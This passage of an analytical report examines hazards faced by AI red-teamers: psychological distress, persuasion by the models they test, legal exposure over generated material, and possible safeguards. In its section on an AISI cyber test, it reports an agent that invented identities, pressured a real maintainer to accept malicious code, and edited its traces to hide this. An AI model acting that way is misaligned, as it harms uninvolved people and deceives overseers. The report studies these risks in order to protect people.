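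Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teamers can be distressed by their work even though, unlike soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, they type sentences to a machine rather than kill living things. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In the original, published in 1963, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The volunteers didn't know that the man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. Mel Slater and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a computer-generated woman as the victim. Their participants knew she wasn't real, yet they still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress and anxiety. Participants who communicated with her only through text also showed stress, though less than those who could see and hear her.

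Pendse and colleagues conclude from this that knowing the harm is simulated doesn't fully protect the person simulating it. They add that red-teamers themselves report guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

### From killing to typing prompts

The studies of soldiers and slaughterhouse workers support the general claim about participation, but they are little help in estimating how large the effect would be in red-teaming. Unlike a soldier who has killed someone and cannot undo it, a tester writes prompts that kill nobody and are meant to stop the model from helping someone who would. Slaughterhouse work is also often dangerous and badly paid, which could make people depressed even if they felt no guilt about the animals.

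The virtual-reality experiment is closer to red-teaming, but it concerns stress in response to a task. Pendse and colleagues write that harming virtual agents can cause "extended states of distress", yet the results they describe from this experiment are immediate reactions, which people also have to horror films, not symptoms weeks later. The experiment suggests that people can still react to something they know is fake, but it doesn't show whether they would later feel lasting guilt. The text-only condition, which most resembles ordinary red-teaming, produced the weaker reaction, although a model that speaks or generates video might produce a stronger one.

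The roles also differ, because the virtual woman in Slater's experiment was the victim, whereas a red-teamer usually treats the model as an accomplice and asks it to help hurt a third person who doesn't exist. The case is different when the material involves someone real, as it apparently did for the *Schuster* plaintiff who had to ask a model how to hurt a woman in a photograph.

Crime novelists imagine terrible acts without constantly suffering moral injury, so imagining such acts can't be enough to cause it. But novelists choose their subject and can abandon it, whereas a red-teamer may have to play a child abuser because the test plan requires it, and receives a fluent reply that makes the exercise feel less like fiction. Playing the attacker may also help, because red-teamers have asked for roughly what appears, while moderators never know what will come up next. Nobody seems to have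 tested whether this sense of control protects testers.

The inference from soldiers to testers is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by showing the same outputs to two groups, only one of which had written the prompts, and following both for several months. Without such an experiment, the case depends heavily on red-teamers' own accounts.

### What red-teamers report

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account, in *AURA*. Between June and August 2023 they surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content and interviewed 22. They later ran workshops with 14 to check their recommendations. They recruited participants through personal contacts, referrals, technology companies and their vendors.

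Only nine of the 67 survey respondents did any red-teaming, and four of them did only red-teaming. Seven of the 22 interviewees did some red-teaming. In the workshops, one person, a volunteer, identified as an AI tester. The study is therefore mainly about moderators and data labellers.

The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with the content, in unbroken stretches of about an hour and a half a day. Across the whole sample, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it. Despite their shorter hours, eight of the nine red-teamers dealt with hate speech, self-harm and misinformation. One interviewee said they had to generate "the worst of the worst of the Internet" and then sift through it. The same person had read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talked, and brought the language back to the team.

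Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. This is almost exactly what the theory of interactional labour predicts. However, they give no statistic and don't say how many of the seven interviewees felt this way, so the finding is best read as something that happens to some red-teamers, not as a measured relationship between skill and guilt.

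Another interviewee liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this". The outputs could be just as nasty either way, so the relief must have come from not having written the prompts. This is only one person's remark, but it fits moral injury better than secondary trauma.

The survey's figures are less alarming than its quotations. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good (3.46 out of 5) and said that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more weekly exposure slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did people who worked longer without a break (0.43). Squaring these correlations shows that weekly exposure could account for about 13% of the variation in sleep, and time without a break for about 18%. Zhang and colleagues published no separate sleep or nightmare scores for the nine red-teamers, and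 nine people would be too few for a reliable estimate.

All the respondents had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. The other four may have been well, or stigma, deadlines or fear for their jobs may have kept them away. Some organisers of red-teaming events have called the events safe because nobody visited the on-call therapists, and Gillespie and colleagues warn against making that assumption.

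Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had both done red-teaming, wrote in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024 that the work takes a deep emotional toll. They wrote about an image of a dead face hanging by its hair, which they expected to remember for far too long.

### The crowdworkers who enjoyed it

Crowdworkers whom Anthropic told to make its chatbot misbehave reported a much better experience. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 of these workers in the United States, who made almost 39,000 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues say that, according to surveys and informal feedback, the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

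The team's published well-being ratings, however, come from a different task, in which some workers later read and rated transcripts of the attacks. The team limited this task to a select group of workers it had a closer relationship with, because it thought reviewing could be riskier than attacking. Fifteen people sent in 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 0.24 for afraid, compared with 1.73 for attentive and 1.33 for active, and one reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

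The reviewers were reading other people's attacks, so their ratings can't test the claim about interactional labour. Low averages can also hide a few unhappy people. An average of 0.24 over 49 responses is a total of about 12 points of shame. That total could come from twelve responses of "slightly ashamed" or from three at the top of the scale, with all other responses at zero. The published averages don't show how the responses were distributed.

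Several differences could explain why Anthropic's workers sounded so much happier than some of Zhang's interviewees:

- **Selection.** Anthropic's attackers could stop whenever they liked, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. The people who disliked the task probably did little of it. An employee whose job is red-teaming can't drift away so easily.
- **Severity.** The chatbot produced only text, and Anthropic told its attackers to stay within their own tolerance and required no particular topic. Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. Six of Zhang's nine red-teamers worked with images, and some interviewees had to test for sexual content and child endangerment.
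- **Duration.** Most attacks lasted between one and four turns. Anthropic asked its reviewers how the tasks they had just finished made them feel, while Zhang and colleagues asked people about the effects of a continuing job. Someone can enjoy an afternoon of outwitting a chatbot and feel differently after a year of it.

Neither group of researchers was entirely independent of the industry. Ganguli and colleagues worked for the company that ran the task, and they sent their survey manually through the same chat channel they used to instruct workers, which may have encouraged polite answers. Most of Zhang's team worked at Microsoft, and employers helped pass on the invitations.

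The findings also conflict less than they seem to. If most testers cope well and a minority suffer badly, average scores would be good but some interviews would be disturbing, and Zhang's own survey shows that pattern. An employer should then focus less on the average tester than on identifying the few who are getting worse.

### What the moderator studies found

Researchers have measured symptoms more carefully among moderators, but *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) finds only a few recent studies and little agreement on what to measure.

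Spence and colleagues recruited moderators online, and 188 of them completed the CORE-10, a ten-question scale of psychological distress. Of these, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range and only 6.9% in the healthy range. Pendse and colleagues misreport the share with moderate to severe distress in this survey as 93.1%. That figure includes everyone outside the healthy range, even those with low or mild distress.

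Moderators who saw distressing content every day had more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month. But when Spence and colleagues controlled for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks, the link with exposure was no longer statistically significant. Good working conditions may protect people from the effects of the content, but distressed people may also see their colleagues as less supportive. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

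An open online survey may attract people who are already unhappy. To address this, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed a single company with about 200 moderators, of whom 160 replied. The share with moderate to severe distress was 24.4%, lower than in the earlier survey. This suggests that the earlier survey may have overstated the problem, although the new sample was also younger, more male and mostly Asian. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general-population study the paper cites. People who saw distressing content daily again scored worse, by four to five points, than people who saw it less often.

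Questionnaires can't establish a diagnosis, and neither survey had a comparison group. A small study by Gauthier and colleagues used clinical interviews and had a comparison group. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technology-support workers who had similar incomes, hours and education. Trained interviewers assessed everyone twice, three months apart.

Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff on a questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of them, and in nobody in the comparison group. This suggests that questionnaire surveys can greatly overstate how many moderators have the disorder. However, one case in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 26%.

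Depression may be the more common problem. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the other workers, and 11 of the 19 moderators had a past diagnosis of major depression, compared with seven of the 26 other workers. After three months the moderators still had more severe PTSD symptoms, mostly too mild for a diagnosis, but the two groups no longer differed in mood disorders. Hazardous drinking was more common in the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues didn't assess the workers before they started the job, so they can't rule out that people already prone to depression were more likely to become moderators.

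Daily hours spent on distressing content did not predict moderators' symptoms, either in the Seattle group or among 166 moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues surveyed in other countries. Most of these people worked with such content for four hours a day or less, so the study could easily have missed an effect of longer exposure. Habitual negative thoughts about oneself were the strongest predictor of symptoms, including those three months later. This is worrying for red-teamers because, according to the theory of interactional labour, their work encourages such thoughts.

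*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) has the longest follow-up. The researchers, who also worked at TaskUs, surveyed 311 of the company's moderators several times over 18 months. Secondary trauma scores barely changed, going from 21.1 to 21.5 and then 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout scores rose slightly.

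TaskUs had offered all of them resilience training, so without a control group nobody can tell whether the training helped. It had also screened applicants for psychological suitability. Only 131 of the 311 were in the final survey. Some of the others may have joined too late, but if the people who suffered most had left, those who remained would look healthy even if the work was harmful. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect, and it could also make an AI company's long-serving red team look healthy.

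### Disturbing content, deadlines and fear of AI

Some of this distress has causes other than the content. In Spence and colleagues' survey, general wellbeing did not vary with exposure, but it was lower among moderators who felt bad about taking breaks. Some moderators have to judge up to a thousand items a shift with more than 95% accuracy. Of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's study who had moved from customer support, half said the move had improved their wellbeing. This suggests that disturbing content is not the only factor, though the company also gave its moderators a specially designed support service.

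Zhang's correlation between exposure and poor sleep has the same ambiguity. People who spend 40 hours a week with harmful content could sleep poorly because of the content or because of the hours they work. Several interviewees complained of pressure to work long hours because their employers measured time or volume.

Red-teamers may also be strained by fear of what AI can do. A tester who watches a model break into a practice network may see nothing gruesome and still go home frightened, because the test suggests that a real attack would work. This fear isn't secondary trauma, since nobody has suffered, and blurring images would not help. The moderator studies offer little guidance because their questionnaires didn't cover it.

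Suppose three of the six testers in the hypothetical four-week test start sleeping badly. One of the vendor's contractors keeps seeing a generated image of a mutilated child. One of the developer's employees has been working until midnight because the release date is fixed. The tester from the government institute has read the model's attack logs and thinks a disaster is likely. All three would report the same problem in a weekly question about sleep, but a cap on hours with violent images would help only the contractor.

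The developer could distinguish distress caused by disturbing content, deadlines and fear of AI by recording when each tester's distress rises. If content is the cause, distress should follow the worst material and ease when the tester switches to harmless prompts under the same deadline. Strain from deadlines should increase towards the release date, even for staff who see nothing disturbing. Fear of AI should rise after an alarming test result and might well continue after the test ends, since the model will still exist.

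## Systems that persuade or target the people testing them

In the hypothetical four-week test, the model convinces the university biologist that the developer is hiding something. A weekly question about sleep would also miss this, because she might sleep soundly, enjoy her work and see nothing to report.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and it can be honest, as when someone makes a sound argument. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for example through lies, flattery or false urgency. Targeting means singling out a particular person to influence or attack, often using information about them. A system might persuade a tester to approve an unsafe model, or manipulate them into revealing a password. An agent could also target the accounts of a tester it had never communicated with.

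### How far one conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to run. The experiments covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Training a model further for persuasion raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting raised it by up to 27%. These methods also made models less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model mattered less, so an employer can't assume that a small model is safe to talk to. The most exposed staff are probably those who test persuasion itself, since they may train or prompt the model to be persuasive.

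Four later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives each group's rise in agreement relative to this control group.

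| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still beat them. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21p, and professional fundraisers by about 7p.

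The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", and their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. This is the best evidence that a persuaded tester would struggle to notice.

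When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Whether trained testers would resist

The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. But testers know they are talking to a machine, and often know it has instructions to persuade them. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn's 2003 review of forewarning experiments found that people who expect an attempt at persuasion generally resist it better. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so knowing the source may not be enough to protect testers.

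The subject matter may also make testers easier to persuade. Most people already have opinions on public policy, whereas a tester may have no view on whether a new model's safeguards work, and no outside authority to check with. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with bad objectives could sway the people auditing it.

The closest experiment on trained staff tested content moderators for the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after having seen it before. In a field experiment with 199 employees of a moderation company, Hause Lin, Marlyn Savio and colleagues (2024) found that seeing false claims at work raised moderators' later belief in them by about 7%. In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, the effect disappeared when moderators were prompted to think about accuracy as they first saw a claim.

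Nobody seems to have measured how arguing with the same system every day for a month affects a tester. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future work. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a conceptual paper, gives reasons to expect an AI to have an advantage in a long exchange: it doesn't tire, has no reputation to protect, and can produce many candidate replies and choose the most persuasive. But testers may get bored or learn a model's habits, and either could make them harder to persuade.

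### Belief change after long contact

The field experiments on moderators are moderately strong evidence that repeated exposure to material changes the beliefs of people whose job is to judge it. The experiments measured small changes in belief about particular claims, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone's whole outlook changes.

The evidence for larger changes is weaker. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* that some Facebook moderators in Phoenix had taken on fringe views after watching conspiracy videos at work. One promoted the idea that the Earth is flat, and a former moderator had begun to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust. Newton relied on interviews, so nobody knows how many moderators changed their minds or what they had believed before. His account is still useful because the moderators knew that much of what they watched was false.

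Chatbots have produced more dramatic cases. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery while talking to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He began to recover after he described the discovery to a different chatbot, which put the chance that it was real close to zero. The transcripts are strong evidence that this can happen, but they can't show how often it does, or whether Brooks would have become deluded about something else without a chatbot.

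Blake Lemoine's job was the most like a red-teamer's. He was a Google engineer who tested the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language and concluded that it was sentient. He went public in June 2022, and Google rejected the claim and dismissed him the next month. Lemoine defended his conclusion, and without a record of his views before the tests, nobody can tell how far the conversations changed them. An engineer who posts on the forum LessWrong as "blaked" was more willing to say he had lost perspective. In January 2023 he described falling in love with a chatbot character within days, although he knew how language models work. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but it suggests that technical knowledge isn't a reliable defence.

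### An agent under test puts pressure on a stranger

People who never chose to talk to a model can also become its targets. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber-attack test in which AI agents had to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data, inside a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

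In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. It also sent people messages and files directly. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

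The agent chose these two developers by coincidence, and neither had any connection with the test. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the project's name matched a keyword from the simulated network's theme, and the second developer's email domain matched an address in the agent's network records. The agent kept trying for 34 hours, gathered information about both developers, and used public records of their work to estimate when its target would be online.

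Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That rate doesn't apply to better-contained tests. AISI had left internet access open, had misconfigured some runs so that the task seemed impossible by legitimate means, and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In addition, one agent took most of these unsanctioned actions.

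Telling a model that a person is real may not protect that person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express) reports that adding a statement that the target was a real outsider did not lower the attack rate.

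Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, but the extent may vary considerably between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0–13%.

Cutting off the internet is a better protection, but only if someone checks that it worked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told during an evaluation that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had given them access. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

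### Testers' own accounts and personal data

None of these reports describes an attack on a tester. But the agent in AISI's test was searching for anything connected with the exercise, and the staff who run an exercise are the people most closely connected with it. Their names may appear in file histories, account names and error logs that an agent can read. An agent that found those names could pose as a colleague who needs a quick approval, or send a file to a tester's home email address, which the employer's security team doesn't monitor.

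Conversations with a model can also expose testers' personal data. Testers who speak as themselves through weeks of persuasion testing may mention their health, family or politics, and everyone with access to the logs can read what they said. AISI does not let researchers share most transcripts from the human-persuader experiments, partly because the transcripts often contain personal data. Red-team logs probably need similar protection, even from the tester's own managers.

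### Protecting judgement and identity

The most important safeguard is to have a second person, who has not talked with the system, check any serious conclusion a tester reaches about it. Brooks's recovery illustrates the value of an outside opinion, and in AISI's test a person outside the exercise challenged the malicious code. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the incident led security specialists to warn against approvals that rest on one person's judgement. The second person should work from test results where possible, because reading a long persuasive transcript might affect them in much the same way as the conversation affected the tester.

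Testers can also record their judgements before and after a session, as participants did in the persuasion experiments. They may reasonably change their minds about the model, since they are testing it to learn about it, but a change on a question unrelated to the test is a warning sign. If the biologist trusted the developer on Monday and distrusts it on Friday, a colleague can ask what she learned in between and whether she learned it only from the model.

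But she might be right, and an employer could misuse this safeguard to dismiss a true complaint by saying her belief came from the model. Someone outside her line of management should therefore investigate whether the complaint is true, regardless of its origin.

Testers should also wait after a session before making consequential decisions, such as approving a release, resigning or sending money. The AI's effect had faded by the follow-up survey, which supports a delay, but the survey took place months later, so employers can't use it to decide whether to wait a day or a fortnight. Reports of immediate danger should be exempt, because a delay could do more harm than a false alarm.

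Testers can protect their identities by using accounts, names and devices that exist only for the test. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. The use of separate test identities is an inference from that advice, though a small one. AISI has concentrated on containing the agent. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests.

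Nobody appears to have tested a second reviewer, before-and-after records, a delay or test identities on red-teamers. The accuracy prompt has been tested on working staff, but they were moderators judging fixed claims. When testers first read a model's statement, asking themselves whether it is true would take almost no effort.

The experimental evidence for limiting the length and speed of a model's replies comes only from members of the public. Among them, the limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 30%, from roughly 14 points to 10. A developer could use such limits when testing for violent content or coding ability, but they would invalidate a test of how persuasive the model is at full strength.

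Test designers also need to check whether the names they invent for companies and employees match real ones, because an agent with internet access might go looking for the real company or person. In a similar coincidence, the theme of AISI's network matched a stranger's project. A web search before the first run would catch the obvious matches.

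## The dangers of holding dangerous knowledge

In the hypothetical four-week test, the university biologist learned a new laboratory step from the model. Even if she sleeps well and her judgement is sound, she will still know the step when her consultancy ends. She could break the law by handling it carelessly, criminals or a foreign government might want it from her, and she can't talk about it at home. Nobody seems to have published a case of prosecutors charging a red-teamer, or of anyone coercing one, over what a model produced. The concern is based on the wording of statutes and on what has happened in comparable jobs.

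### What the tester takes home

Reading a dangerous answer is seldom a crime, but keeping or sharing it can be. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Safety testing probably qualifies as one, but a tester might have to explain it in a police interview. A letter from the employer would help. In the United States, showing certain unpublished technical information to a foreign colleague counts as an export and may need a licence, even within the same office.

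Independent testers also risk trouble with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes that usage policies generally prohibit prompts that elicit harmful output, so a tester can breach the terms of service just by testing. It proposes that developers promise to protect people who test in good faith. Such a promise would not bind a prosecutor, however.

Red-teamers may know about unpublished weaknesses, and spies already target people who do. In January 2021 Google reported that hackers backed by the North Korean government had posed as security researchers online, invited real researchers to collaborate, and sent them files containing malware. Bribery is another danger, especially where pay is low. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' data.

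Secrecy can be a strain in itself. Michael Slepian and colleagues (2017) studied more than 13,000 secrets and found that people's minds wandered to their secrets more often than they had to hide them in conversation. Only the mind-wandering was associated with lower wellbeing. These were personal secrets, such as infidelity, so the finding may not apply to a laboratory protocol. But a tester who can't discuss work with friends loses an obvious way to stop dwelling on it.

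Testers' duty to keep the information secret has no natural end. Five years after a test, a biologist may want to publish related research and have to wonder whether one of her ideas came from the test. An employer could partly ease this burden by telling former testers when the information becomes public, but only if someone keeps a record of who learned what.

### Child sexual abuse material in US law

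For most kinds of harmful output, a tester breaks the law only by misusing it, but producing a sexual image of a child may itself be an offence.

US federal law bans possessing child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look just like a real child. A separate statute, section 1466A, covers obscene images of child abuse even if the child doesn't exist. The law firm Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that the obscenity requirement was a response to a 2002 Supreme Court decision that struck down an earlier ban on virtual images. Producing an image covered by section 1466A carries five to twenty years in prison.

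The Constitution limits prosecutions over images that involve no real child, a problem that the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn (2024) examines in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*. A tester can't count on this limit, because they can't know in advance whether a model will reproduce a real child's face from its training data. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) includes individual developers and researchers among those whom a model's output can expose to legal risk.

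Neither federal statute has an exception for safety testing. Both have a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and lets nobody else see them. That might protect a tester who comes across an image by accident, but it won't protect a team that sets out to produce many. A tester who attaches the image to a bug report, as is usual, could also lose the defence, because colleagues would see it.

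Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes Pfefferkorn saying that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but a state can't exempt anyone from federal law. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, which would protect people from prosecution if they meet set conditions. According to Newser's summary of a later article, she compares the situation with hacking, where the Justice Department didn't protect good-faith security researchers until 2022, after major attacks by Russian hackers. OpenAI also asks for a good-faith safe harbour in its *Child Protection Blueprint*, but at state level.

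Developers have an interest in this proposal because it would protect them as well as their staff. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI, whose chatbot Grok prompted Pfefferkorn's article, is keen to make its model safer. A safe harbour would let developers test properly but wouldn't require them to.

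Until the law changes, testers have to work with substitutes. The industry group Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises firms to set up protocols beforehand and to keep tests realistic but within legal boundaries. A firm could, for instance, check whether a model refuses a request without letting it generate an image. This protects the tester from prosecution and from seeing the image, though it can't show what the model would have produced.

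### Britain's scheme for authorised testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed to let approved organisations test whether AI models could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who had not consented. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they run such tests. The announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says that ministers could designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers. It also says that the foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

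The proposal became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and the relevant sections took effect two months later. But those sections only allow ministers to create a defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early October 2026, so a British tester who generates an illegal image would still have no defence under the scheme.

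Under the regulations, ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, and suspend or withdraw it. The memorandum also leaves open the option of making it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions. Before starting, a tester should therefore ask whether the authorisation covers each person or only the organisation, which matters most to contractors hired through a vendor. The tester should also ask what happens to images already on the system if ministers suspend the authorisation halfway through.

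The defence would remove a legal risk, but the images would be just as distressing. It also covers only sexual and obscenity offences, so it wouldn't protect someone who had saved instructions for a weapon.

### Nuclear information that is classified from the start

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, classifies information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as soon as it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Department of Energy holds that the rule can cover work by private citizens who have never seen a government file. Read literally, the rule would also cover a chatbot's answer on these subjects, but no court is known to have decided that.

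The courts have barely tested the rule on people either. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

If a model describes part of a weapon, an ordinary red-teamer can't tell whether the description is accurate, and so can't tell whether it is classified. Asking a weapons scientist won't help, because confirming the description would itself give away a secret. Anyone who passes such information on with reason to believe it will help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison.

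Anthropic's solution was to have people who already knew nuclear secrets do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

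After a year of tests, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators that a conversation was risky, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic and the government then used it to build a classifier that separates harmless nuclear conversations from concerning ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* adds that Anthropic and the government validated the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, and that the NNSA checked its classifications. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing.

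This arrangement protects staff on both sides. The NNSA's testers were legally allowed to see what the model produced and had colleagues they could discuss it with. Anthropic's staff could build a safeguard from the indicators without reading any classified answers. But Anthropic has to trust the NNSA's judgement, since it can't check the underlying results.

Developers would find it hard to copy the whole arrangement for biology. Most dangerous biological knowledge isn't classified, and many of the people who can judge it work at universities and have no security clearance.

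### Protections for the public and the tester

A developer can still adopt parts of the arrangement. The table lists the main measures and what each could do. Nobody appears to have tested these measures on red-teamers, so the entries are judgements.

| Measure | For the public | For the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | Keeps testing to approved purposes | Proves that the employer asked for the work |
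| Need-to-know (information goes only to those whose task requires it) | Leaves fewer people who could leak | Leaves fewer secrets to keep |
| Split tasks | Stops one person from leaking a whole result | Means that nobody can force out of them what they never knew |
| Secure storage | Makes copies harder to steal | Keeps copies off their own devices, and access logs can clear them after a leak |
| Vetting | May exclude people likely to misuse the information | Can reveal debts or threats while the employer can still help |
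| Travel and exit procedures | Make theft and recruitment harder | Provide a clean laptop for trips and a written list of what stays secret |
| A named officer | Puts one person in charge of an unexpected finding | Relieves them of deciding alone whom to tell |

Dividing tasks among staff deserves the most attention in biology testing, where the combination of answers matters most. One expert might grade the model's answers on obtaining materials while another grades its laboratory advice, and the report's author sees only their scores. If a single answer contains the whole procedure, software has to divide it before anyone reads it. Someone may still need to judge whether the parts work together, and that person will need the strongest protection.

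Splitting the work makes each tester less useful to a criminal, but this deters only criminals who know about it. A developer may therefore protect its testers better by announcing that none of them sees a complete result than by keeping its whole system secret.

Testers also need to know what they can say in public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by an industry body in March 2025, warns that reporting test results could draw attention to ways of misusing AI. It proposes three tiers of disclosure, based on who should receive the information. The tiers are for companies' reports, but an employer could also apply them to staff. The biologist would then know before a conference which findings she could discuss.

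The named officer matters most when a tester finds something outside their assignment. If the vendor's contractor comes across a working protocol, she should stop, note the log number, and phone the officer. She should not take a screenshot, file a bug report, or ask the model to explain. The officer can then lock the log, decide whether an expert or the government should see it, and tell her in writing what she may say.

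The officer needs legal advice before starting a test that could produce a sexual image of a child. Keeping the image could count as possession, and deleting it could destroy evidence that the police need.

### Reliability programmes in pathogen laboratories

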